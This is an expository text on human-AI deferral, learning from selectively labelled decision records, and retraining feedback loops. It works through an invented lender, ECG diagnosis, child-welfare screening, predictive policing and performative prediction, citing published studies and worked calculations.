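Many organisations start with a log of decisions made entirely by humans. Such a log contains bandit feedback, meaning that it records the result of the action taken but not of the alternatives. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (2021) considers how to combine humans and models using this kind of data. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) gives the example of a company that knows whether customers bought at the price it offered, but not whether they would have bought at another price. The paper aims to assign each future case to a human or a model, either of which could then act alone.

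The log provides more direct evidence about human decisions than about the model's. The value of human decisions is their average reward in the log. An evaluator can estimate the model's value from the cases where the human chose the model's action, weighting them to represent the rest.

For band B, the first calculation gives the correct value of review, 12. The second gives +80 for automatic approval, the same misleading figure that weighting produced earlier. A learning algorithm that relied on these figures would choose automatic approval for the band.

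### Whether humans perform the same on deferred cases

Estimating the effect of deferral from a log recorded beforehand also requires assuming that humans will decide a case the same way after the system is introduced. Simulated evaluations that combine a model's answers with separately collected human answers rely on the same assumption.

People may well adapt. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, note that doctors have reported learning over time how to interpret alerts about cardiac arrest. In their model, a machine advises a human who has information the machine lacks. In the worst case, the machine can do little better than try its possible rules one at a time, because it never observes what the human would have done with different advice. The model concerns advice, not deferral, but it suggests that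 an effect measured in the first months may not last.

#### Clinicians told that a model has abstained

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination.

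The clinicians had no AI predictions for the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions and 134 to see them with the wrong ones withheld. The second group saw a message that the model deferred to them in place of each withheld prediction. The researchers also withheld some correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld, to imitate an imperfect system.

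The table covers only the conditions for which the second version withheld its prediction:

| Clinicians' treatment decisions | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed 11 more than they did without AI. A simulation based on their unaided decisions would have predicted no change. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy could have overlooked the problem.

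Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm that it did not mean this. Seeing predictions for the other conditions may also have drawn their attention to those conditions. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by two points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference reliably.

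The result comes from an online survey in which the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the change from the baseline. It would not easily explain why only one type of error increased when the model abstained. A group that completed all nine cases without AI would have shown how much of the change was due to tiredness.

#### Reviewers whose cases are mostly alike

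Deferral also changes the mix of cases that humans see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined which cases three deferral systems passed to humans. In a set of chest X-rays where 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, systems that deferred 10% of all cases deferred 38% to 48% of the images with that condition. When the researchers removed training examples of one class from sets of galaxy images and tweets, that class's share of deferred cases rose from about half to about 90% in five of six tests.

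They then asked 226 people, recruited online, to each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. They randomly assigned participants to one of three mixes and did not tell them whether their answers were right.

| Share of smooth images | Accuracy on smooth images | Accuracy on non-smooth images | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | About 78% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |
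| 10% | 79% | About 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the others. If people had kept the accuracy they had with the even mix, they would have been right on about 73% of images in the second row and 77% in the third. Their actual accuracy was about 8 and 11 points lower, respectively.

Participants made more errors on whichever class was common. This is the opposite of the better-known finding that people tend to miss rare targets, such as weapons in luggage. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and doubted themselves after a long run of the same answer. Consistent with this, when 90% of the images were smooth, participants answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. In both uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a longer run were more likely to be wrong, though the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

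Professional reviewers who get feedback, or who know that their cases are unevenly mixed, may not make this mistake. Still, the experiment is good evidence that human accuracy on a given kind of case isn't fixed. Moving the deferral threshold changes the caseload, which can change how people decide. The safest accuracy figures come from decisions reviewers made under the current policy, and the organisation should measure accuracy again after it moves the threshold.

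A small change in the officers' decisions would matter to the invented lender, whose estimate for reviewing band B comes from a time when officers saw both bands. Each time an officer approves someone who defaults instead of someone who would have repaid, the lender loses the 1 it would have earned and the 3 that the default costs, for a total of 4. Since reviewing band B is worth only 12, three such mistakes would leave the lender no better off than if it automatically declined the whole band.

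## Training a model on selectively labelled records

An organisation that defers some cases to humans needs a model for the rest, and usually trains it on the outcomes of past human decisions. If the humans were good at screening, the model can learn that a danger sign is harmless.

Suppose the invented lender finds a second feature in its old application forms, namely whether the applicant had lost a job in the past year. Officers usually declined band B applicants with a recent job loss, but made exceptions for those who explained it convincingly in the interview, for example by saying they had already accepted a new job.

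| Band B | Recent job loss | No job loss | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Approved | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Defaults among the approved | 2 (10%) | 18 (22.5%) | 20 (20%) |
| Defaults if the officers had approved the declined | 70 (70%) | 50 (25%) | 120 (40%) |
| Defaults if the officers had approved everyone | 72 (60%) | 68 (24.3%) | 140 (35%) |

A model trained on the approved loans would learn that a recent job loss cuts the risk of default by more than half, when a job loss actually more than doubles the risk. If the lender used the model to pick the 120 safest applicants in band B, it would approve everyone with a recent job loss. It would expect 12 defaults and get 72. As before, testing the model on other approved loans would not reveal the mistake.

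The error exists only because the officers chose well. Reweighting doesn't correct it, because counting each of the 20 loans six times still gives a default rate of 10%.

### Effects on a deferral model

A deferral model has to predict two things for each case: whether it would make an error itself, and whether the human would. Selective labels distort both predictions. Suppose the lender's model would approve everyone in band B:

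| Right decisions in band B | Recent job loss | No job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approved loans only, model | 90% | 77.5% |
| Approved loans only, officers | 90% | 77.5% |
| All applicants, model | 40% | 75.7% |
| All applicants, officers | 73.3% | 40% |

The model and the officers always tie on approved loans, because every decision in that data is an approval. The data excludes the officers' 70 correct refusals of people who had lost a job and their 150 wrong refusals of people who had not.

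If the lender deferred the cases the model was less certain about, it would send applicants without a job loss to the officers and automatically approve those with one. Under the lender's payoffs, this policy is worth about −166. The opposite policy is worth about 18, and reviewing all of band B is worth 12.

In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested using the selection bias itself as a reason to defer. A lender would send officers the kinds of applicant for which it has the fewest outcomes. Officers approved 17% of band B applicants with a recent job loss and 29% of the others, so this rule would correctly defer the applicants with a recent job loss first. The researchers did not test the idea, and it would work here only because officers approved fewer people in the group where their judgement was most useful.

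### Electrocardiogram models trained on tested patients

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* examines the same problem in the diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart muscle. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, shows some forms of the condition clearly, but others, including unstable angina, can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by examining the heart's arteries with a catheter, which they do only for selected patients.

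The study divides cases of disease into those that an ECG model could detect and those it could not. Let a be the chance that doctors test a patient who has undetectable disease, and b the chance that they test a patient with the same ECG who does not have it. Then:

Odds of undetectable disease among the tested = (odds among all patients) × a/b

Doctors test most patients whose ECG looks abnormal, so a and b are similar for them. They test a patient with a normal ECG mainly because of something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, so a is much larger than b. In one of the study's simulations, a is 81.5% and b is 13.5% for the most normal ECGs, while both are 90% for the most abnormal ones. Its settings imply these rates of disease:

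| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

In this simulation, 70% of disease cases were undetectable from the ECG. A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would rank an abnormal ECG as safer than a normal one, and its AUROC among untested patients was 0.38, worse than guessing. With testing this selective, the AUROC fell below 0.5 once undetectable disease made up about 35% to 40% of cases. The ranking reversed only when there was both undetectable disease and selective testing.

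The researchers then further trained three existing ECG models on records from an urban hospital's emergency department. The training records came from patients who had a catheter examination within ten days, and the models were trained to predict which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. There were 2,437 visits with a catheter examination in that period, and 65,854 with neither a catheter examination nor a stress test.

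Among the tested patients, the three models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Nobody knows which untested patients had the condition, so the researchers checked how well the models predicted major cardiac events within 30 days among these patients. The AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, and those for death within 30 days were also below 0.5.

To find out whether the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained other models on patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone a catheter examination, and applied them to the first hospital's patients:

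| Condition the model learned to predict | AUROC for that condition, Chongqing | AUROC for cardiac events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |
| Complete blockage of an artery | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.310 |

The rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of scores to 30.5% in the highest for the artery-blockage model, but fell from 34.3% to 5.7% for the unstable-angina model. Unstable angina accounted for 70% of the acute coronary syndrome labels in the training data, which helps explain why the combined model was almost useless.

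Selective testing may not fully explain the unstable-angina result. In the Chongqing data, patients with heart attacks counted as negative cases for unstable angina, so the model could have learned to give a low score to any ECG that showed a heart attack. Among patients who had the catheter examination, the model also tended to give lower scores to those who had cardiac events than to those who did not (AUROC 0.402). The three models trained at the first hospital are better evidence for the selective-testing explanation, although their test used different outcomes for examined and untested patients.

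The practical advice is to train the model to predict a condition that its inputs can reveal, and to evaluate it on people who weren't tested. In the simulation, training only on detectable disease gave an AUROC of 0.638 among untested patients, as good as weights that used the doctors' unrecorded information. However, the predicted risks were less accurate because they left out the undetectable cases. This remedy also requires records that distinguish the types of disease. A lender that records only "default" can't tell which defaults were predictable from the application form and which only from an interview.

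### Treating consistent rejections as labels

When people almost always reject a certain kind of case, an organisation may decide to trust them. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed the following method in 2018:

1. Train a model to predict the chance, P(D = 1 | X), that a human lets a case through. This is possible because the records contain every decision.
2. Find the rejected cases where this chance is below a small cut-off, such as 5%.
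3. Give those cases the outcome that the humans' decision implies. For a refused loan this is a default, and for a call that a child-welfare hotline turned away it is no removal from home.
4. Add them to the cases with observed outcomes and train the final model, with weights if necessary.

A low predicted chance of acceptance does not always mean that experts agree. If each case has only one decision-maker, one strict person may account for most rejections of a certain kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) therefore used influence functions, which estimate how much each past record affects a particular prediction. A prediction of rejection is better evidence of agreement if it depends on many people's decisions.

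The 2018 test used the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to the Allegheny County hotline. With a cut-off of 5%, the extra labels lowered the predicted risk for calls that screeners were very likely to turn away. They made no difference to overall performance, which De-Arteaga and colleagues think is because few calls fell below the cut-off.

The researchers also altered the data so that screeners investigated only the calls most likely to need it and were always right to turn away the rest. A model trained only on investigated calls then performed poorly on the calls that screeners had turned away. Tests on investigated calls did not reveal the problem, and adding the extra labels fixed it. This shows that the method can pass on expert knowledge, but the researchers had made the screeners correct by design.

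The method doesn't address the job-loss problem. Officers approved 17% of those applicants, so a 5% cut-off would add no labels. With a 20% cut-off, the lender would record all 100 refusals as defaults and estimate a default rate of 85% for the group. That estimate is too high, but it would lead to a better decision than the 10% estimated from approved loans. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that their method neither solves nor worsens the problem of unrecorded information, because it adds no labels to cases where that information leads people to different decisions. This is true only while the cut-off is low.

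#### When the experts agree and are all wrong

Suppose that only five of the 100 applicants whom officers declined after a job loss would have defaulted. The true rate for the group would then be 7 in 120, or about 6%, but the lender's records would be the same. The method would still count all 100 as defaults and estimate 85%.

The lender could not detect the error by testing the model on data with the same added labels, because the model would appear accurate whenever it repeated the officers' mistake. If the officers agreed more, the problem would get worse, because more of their mistaken refusals would fall below the cut-off.

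The extra labels therefore need supporting evidence from outside the decisions. If a law bars the release of certain defendants, judges will always detain them, but their agreement is not evidence of how those defendants would behave. A hospital could check whether patients whom doctors consistently chose not to test were later admitted. An organisation without such evidence can still use the method to identify the kinds of case where the model's predictions contradict confident experts, and then investigate which is right.

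### Using differences between decision-makers

In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao train a model using cases where decision-makers disagree. They treat the decision-maker's identity as an instrumental variable, which affects whether an outcome is recorded but is otherwise unrelated to that outcome. A loan officer's identity qualifies if the lender assigns comparable applications at random, officers differ in how often they approve, and the choice of officer affects only the approval decision.

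The method comes in two versions. If Z identifies the decision-maker, the first version estimates the risk for people with features X as:

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

With two officers, this is the difference in their defaults divided by the difference in their approvals. In the earlier example of two officers who shared band B equally, the lenient one had 17 defaults among 80 approvals and the strict one had 3 among 20. The formula gives (17 − 3)/(80 − 20), or 23.3%, but the true rate is 35%. At 23.3%, automatic approval appears to be worth about 27, more than the 12 from review, so the lender would automate band B by mistake.

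The formula fails because it also assumes that the extra people a lenient officer approves are as risky, on average, as everyone with the same recorded features. Officers violate this assumption when they use their interviews to approve the safest people first. It holds if X contains everything relevant to the outcome, or if unrecorded information changes every officer's chance of approving an applicant by the same number of percentage points. Chen, Li and Mao consider the assumption too strong for many real decisions.

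Their second version avoids this assumption by using bounds. It has four steps:

1. Split the data into several parts.
2. For each part, use the other parts to estimate how often each decision-maker lets through people with features X, and how often those people have the outcome.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest possible risk for each X, using the narrowest limits that the decision-makers' records allow.
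4. Give each case the label that minimises the worst possible loss, with more weight where a mistake would be costlier, and train an ordinary classifier on the result.

For a yes-or-no outcome with limits l and u, the weight is w = max(2u − 1, 0) + min(2l − 1, 0). The label is "event" if w is positive and "no event" if it is negative. For band B the limits are 8.5% and 68.5%, so w = 0.37 − 0.83 = −0.46, and the classifier is trained to predict repayment.

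That formula treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The lender loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at a 25% default risk. If band B's risk is at its upper limit, approving an applicant costs the lender 4 × 0.685 − 1 = 1.74 on average. If the risk is at its lower limit, declining one costs 1 − 4 × 0.085 = 0.66. Because the first cost is larger, the method would label band B "decline" if it used the lender's payoffs. The weights therefore need to reflect the real costs of each error.

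Chen, Li and Mao tested both versions on 10,459 home-loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned applications to them at random, and hid the outcomes of the applications the officers declined. The officers' decisions depended partly on a hidden variable, constructed from the part of repayment that the recorded features could not predict.

Reweighting did about as well as training on approved loans alone. The advantage of the instrumental-variable methods was greater when the hidden variable had more influence. The version based on bounds did better than the first version even when the first version's assumption held, perhaps because the first version divides one estimated difference by another, which gives unstable results.

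The experiment is a reasonable test of the method, but every applicant in the data had originally received a loan, and the experiment's design guaranteed random assignment. Like contraction, the method could mislead a lender that sends its most difficult applications to particular officers. If every officer rejects a certain kind of applicant, the first formula divides by zero and the bounds run from 0% to 100%.

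### Pseudo-labels for untested patients

Many medical datasets record untested patients as healthy. A model trained on them underestimates risk for groups that doctors test too rarely. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, by Chang and Wiens, gives the example of women, whom doctors have tested too little for cardiovascular disease. Their method replaces the assumed "healthy" labels with estimates, known as pseudo-labels:

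1. Train a risk model on tested patients, and a second model to predict each patient's chance of getting a test. The second model also uses group membership, such as sex.
2. Keep the test results of tested patients. Label each untested patient with the risk model's prediction, such as 30%.
3. Retrain the risk model on everyone. For untested patients, add a penalty that lowers the predicted risk, with a stronger effect when a test was more likely.
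4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle.

Let ŷ be the new predicted risk, t̂ the chance of a test and Q the pseudo-label. The penalty for an untested patient is −Q × log(1 − ŷt̂). For a single patient with a pseudo-label of 30%, the best prediction in the next round would be about 27% if the chance of a test was 50%, and about 24% if it was 90%. If the chance was zero, the prediction would stay at 30%, based entirely on extrapolation from other patients.

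The method assumes ignorability and that group membership has no effect on the outcome once X is known. Under these assumptions, a model trained only on tested patients would be right if it had enough data on every kind of patient. The pseudo-labels are meant to help when doctors follow sharp rules about whom to test, which leaves few labels for some kinds of patient.

In one set of simulations, doctors tested 25% of patients. One group had half the other's rate of disease but was twice as likely to be tested. The median AUROC was 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy, 0.787 for a model that used pseudo-labels, and 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients. Pseudo-labels gave more consistent results across different relationships between features and disease, with a lowest AUROC of 0.768, against 0.623 for training on tested patients alone. The largest difference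 in performance between the two groups was also smaller with pseudo-labels.

Chang and Wiens also predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the records of 5,301 hospital patients. About 90% had received the relevant blood test, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct and hid some of them under simulated testing policies. In the main comparison, pseudo-labels gave a median AUROC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next-best method and 0.633 for a model with every label. The predictions were weak even with full labels. Three other methods had smaller gaps between Black and white patients than pseudo-labels did.

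These tests measured how well the models ranked patients. They do not establish that the predicted risks were accurate, and a lender would need accurate risks to calculate the value of automation. For the lender's applicants with a recent job loss, the first model would predict a 10% risk, or 10 defaults among the 100 people whom officers declined. The true number is 70, and the penalty would push the estimate even lower.

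### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mainly on what the decision-makers knew and how cases reached them, so an organisation should find this out before comparing algorithms.

| What is known about past decisions | Reasonable approach | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded features explain them, and people let through some of every kind of case | Train on observed outcomes, with weights if needed, and try pseudo-labels where outcomes are scarce | Unrecorded information related to the outcome |
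| People almost always reject certain kinds of case, and independent evidence supports them | Treat those rejections as labels | A mistake that the experts share |
| People used unrecorded information, but cases reached them at random and their leniency differed | Train on bounds from the different decision-makers | Non-random assignment, or kinds of case that everyone rejects |
| People used unrecorded information, and cases did not reach them at random | Keep sending the affected cases to humans | Humans who are worse than the model on those cases |

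An organisation can combine the second and third approaches, because one uses cases where decision-makers agree and the other uses cases where they differ. Before using any approach, it should check whether the model's inputs could reveal the outcome. The ECG models failed on untested patients partly because their labels included disease that no ECG could show.

The lender can't use the first approach for band B because the officers interview applicants, and the second is unsuitable because they make exceptions for people who recently lost a job. The lender could use the third if it assigned applications at random. But the resulting bounds on the value of approving all of band B run from −696 to +264, so the lender has no good reason to replace the officers there.

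## Retraining on a policy's own decisions

A model trained once on selectively labelled records inherits the gaps that past decision-makers left. If an organisation then lets the model decide cases and retrains it on the results, the model's own decisions determine which outcomes enter its next training set. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, call this an ML model feedback loop. The loop exists only when the decision controls which cases join the training data, so a lender that learned every applicant's outcome could retrain repeatedly without creating one.

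The invented lender could start such a loop by replacing its officers with a model. The lender breaks even at a default rate of 25%, so the model approves any band with a predicted rate at or below that. Each round lasts long enough for the loans to mature.

1. The lender trains the first model on the officers' approved loans, which have default rates of 5% in band A and 20% in band B. The model approves everyone.
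2. The next 1,000 loans produce 33 defaults in band A (5.5%) and 140 in band B (35%).
3. The lender retrains the model on these outcomes, and the model stops approving band B.
4. From then on, only band A produces outcomes.

The lender lost 160 on band B in the second step, but it could count the defaults, so its next model was better. Now suppose the local economy improves and band B's true default rate falls to 15%. Approving the band would earn 400 × (0.85 − 3 × 0.15) = 160 a round. But the lender's estimate for the band stays at 35% however often it retrains, because it makes no loans there that could change the figure.

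### Why some errors last

A group can also lose access to loans through bad luck. Suppose the lender opens to a new group of applicants whose true default rate is 15%. It makes ten loans and stops lending to the group if more than 25% of them default, so three defaults are enough. The chances of zero, one and two defaults are 0.197, 0.347 and 0.276, which gives:

P(3 or more defaults in 10 loans) = 1 − (0.197 + 0.347 + 0.276) = 0.18

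The lender would therefore stop lending to nearly one in five such groups after their first ten loans. Those groups' recorded default rates would average 33%, more than twice the true rate, with no later loans to correct them.

The opposite mistake is to keep lending to a group whose true rate is 35%. Such a group has a 26% chance of passing the first check, but it then receives more loans and produces more defaults. The table shows what happens if the lender checks each group's whole record after every ten loans:

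| Loans before the check | Chance that the lender has shut out the 15% group | Chance that it is still lending to the 35% group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 20 | 20% | 16% |
| 30 | 22% | 8% |

The lender forgoes an average of 0.40 for each safe applicant it declines and loses the same amount for each risky one it approves. But retraining eliminates wrongful approvals and lets wrongful refusals accumulate, so the policy becomes too strict over time.

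More loans before the first check would help. With 50 loans instead of ten, the chance of shutting out the 15% group at that check falls from 18% to 3%. For a group with a true rate of 22%, which is closer to the cut-off, it falls only from 38% to 30%.

The general version of this problem is repeated choice under bandit feedback, where a learner sees only the results of its own choices. A greedy learner always takes the option that looks best so far. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which a greedy learner tries each option once and then has a one-in-four chance of staying with the wrong one forever. The learner would recover if it saw the result of every option each time, so the cause is the missing feedback rather than the sequential arrival of the data.

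*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews later proofs that such failures can remain likely even when the learner starts with many samples, and that some chance of permanent failure is typical. In *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), learners who were pessimistic about their options failed about as often as those who used the averages without adjustment.

Greedy learning can succeed when the outcome is a linear function of recorded features, because cases from one group then help the learner estimate outcomes for another. A lender could not check this linearity assumption for a group it does not lend to.

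Keeping older, complete records in the training set is not enough either. Chen, Huang and Liu (2026) prove this in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* for a cloud provider that sets its server capacity from predicted demand. When demand exceeds capacity, the provider learns only that demand was higher. Suppose demand is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and the provider sets capacity at its estimate of average demand. If it starts at the correct average of 50, the demands it observes in full will average 25. If the old, complete records get half the weight each time the provider retrains, its estimate falls to 37.5, then about 34, and eventually about 33. The old records limit the fall, but the estimate is still a third too low.

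### When humans see only the hard cases

A deferral policy can create the same loop in its estimates of human skill. Once the lender automates band A, all of its officers' new decisions come from band B. The default rate on the loans they approve rises from 7.3% to 20%, even if they judge band B as before. A manager who mistook this rise for declining skill might automate more, which could leave the officers with an even harder mix of cases.

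Comparing officers only on similar cases avoids that mistake for band B, but for band A the lender has only its ageing figures from before automation. Officers who no longer handle easy cases may also get worse at them.

Underestimates of human skill also last longer than overestimates. Suppose reviewers are right on 90% of a certain kind of case and the model is right on 85%. The organisation checks 20 reviews and automates these cases if the reviewers were right on fewer than 85% of them. There is a 13% chance that the reviewers will make at least four errors, in which case the organisation would automate the cases and stop collecting the reviews that could reveal its mistake. If it overestimated the reviewers instead, it would keep sending them cases and could discover the error. Repeated over many kinds of case, this process leads to too much automation.

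In content moderation, where the labels are human judgements, the training data also become narrower because new labels come only from posts that were difficult for the model. If the platform also treats the model's automatic decisions as labels, it trains the next model to reproduce the current model's decisions.

### Decisions that change the outcome

The loops described so far hide outcomes, but a decision can also change an outcome that the organisation later observes. For example, Pagan and colleagues describe a lender that charges people with a high predicted risk a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default.

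Suppose a group's default rate is 10% plus 0.4 times the rate the lender predicts. If the lender predicts 10%, the actual rate is 14%. If it retrains and predicts 14%, the rate becomes 15.6%. With further retraining, the rate rises to about 16.2% and eventually settles at about 16.7%. The prediction is then correct, partly because it affects the default rate.

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in 2020 for settings where deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that follow its deployment would not change it, as with the prediction of 16.7%. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower prediction error after being deployed. The paper compares stable models to echo chambers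 because the data they produce give no reason to change them, even when a better model exists.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε limits how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, β limits how strongly the training calculation responds to a change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the interest-rate example the factor is 0.4, so the distance shrinks from 6.7 points to 2.7 and then 1.1.

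#### Self-fulfilling predictions in medicine

A model can keep predicting well while the decisions based on it harm patients, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) explain in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help most.

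With invented survival rates and equal numbers of patients in the two groups, the result could look like this:

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The AUROC rises because the hospital has worsened the outcomes of patients who were predicted to do poorly. The AUROC can fall when a hospital that previously treated nobody gives high-risk patients an effective treatment, because the treatment prevents some of the events the model predicted. The hospital might then abandon a useful model.

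Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose predicted risks are accurate both before and after deployment has not improved treatment. For every kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or the change had no effect. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. They recommend monitoring treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. They consider the best test to be a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers.

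A policy can both hide outcomes and change them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, from patients with a predicted survival chance below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may worsen. Later improvements might make ECMO worthwhile for them, but the hospital would not find out.

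Some predictions change only how an outcome comes about. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that these predictions also prevent doctors from learning. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction did not cause the death, but the records would look the same if it had. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This helps only if some similar patients received treatment despite a poor prediction.

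### Decisions that determine where events are detected

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to decide where to send officers, who then record the incidents they find there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded incident, and its colour shows which of two areas, A or B, the incident was recorded in. Every day, the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

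In an urn model of predictive policing, the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides which area an officer visits, and finding a crime there adds another ball of that colour. Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to area A and an 11% chance in area B. Area B gains slightly more balls per visit, which leads to more visits and more balls. In the long run, all the patrols go to area B, although its crime rate is only one percentage point higher. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting balls and chance. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every possible split is equally likely.

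Crime reports from residents weaken this loop because they don't depend on where officers go. Suppose the true crime rates are 10% in area A and 30% in area B, and the software gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries. Ensign and colleagues' formula then gives area A about 18% of patrols, although it has 25% of the crime. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, which is doubtful.

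The policing loop differs from the lender's in two ways. A lender that keeps approving risky applicants eventually sees them default, but police who visit an area too often find more crime there, which seems to justify the visits. The lender also has a list of the people it declined and knows that their outcomes are missing. Police have no list of undetected crimes, so an area they rarely visit can look safe.

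Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that officers find. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the police discard 90% of the incidents found there and 10% of those found in area B. Like inverse-probability weighting, this is meant to correct for uneven sampling, and it requires some patrols in every area. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, the correct share of patrols for one of two areas was 56.7%. The original urn model eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected version came close to the right share. The correction would not account for officers detecting crime more easily in one area than in the other.

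### Proof that retraining can fail in an unchanging population

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem assumes that the organisation sees everyone's outcome after each round. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the theorem's guarantee can fail when a lender sees outcomes only for applicants its model accepts. The paper's counterexample works even if the population does not respond to the model.

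In the example, every applicant would repay. The only feature, x, is +1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. The model has one parameter, θ, which ranges from 0 to B. It predicts a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%. Training chooses the θ with the lowest log loss, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to what happened.

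If the lender saw everyone's outcome, the average loss would be:

Loss = 0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of the loss is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) − 0.1, which is at least 0.4 for every permitted θ. The loss therefore rises with θ and is lowest at θ = 0. At that value, the model predicts 50% for everyone, and the lender accepts them all.

Now suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0. It accepts only the applicants with x = +1, all of whom repay. The loss on those applicants is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining chooses the maximum, B. The new model accepts the same people, and the next round of retraining chooses B again. If B is 5, the results are:

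| θ | Share of applicants accepted | Loss on accepted applicants | Loss on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.007 | 4.51 |

The lender's model ends up as far from the right one as the parameter range allows. It rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while its measured loss is almost zero.

This proof uses a deliberately crude model that cannot predict a high chance of repayment for both groups. A more flexible model might avoid the error. The proof shows that retraining on accepted cases is not guaranteed in general to find the right model, but it doesn't show how often real lenders make errors this large.

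### Training against the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to train on rejected applicants as well as accepted ones, using the features the lender has recorded. Training uses the actual outcome for each accepted applicant. For each rejected applicant, it uses lower and upper bounds on the chance of repayment and penalises the model according to whichever bound gives the larger loss. They use a smooth upper bound on this worst-case loss.

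The lender can narrow the limits by assuming that applicants with similar features have similar chances of repayment. Suppose accepted applicants with a credit score of 60 repay 70% of the time, and the chance of repayment changes by at most one percentage point for each point of score. A rejected applicant with a score of 50 must then have a repayment chance between 60% and 80%. The limits can narrow further as the lender observes outcomes for more kinds of applicant.

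The guarantee concerns the distance between model parameters. Let κ be the largest possible gap between one worst-case update and the update the lender would make with every outcome, and let η be the factor εβ/γ from Perdomo and colleagues' theorem. If η is below 1, the model eventually stays within this distance of the stable model:

Maximum distance = κ/(1 − η)

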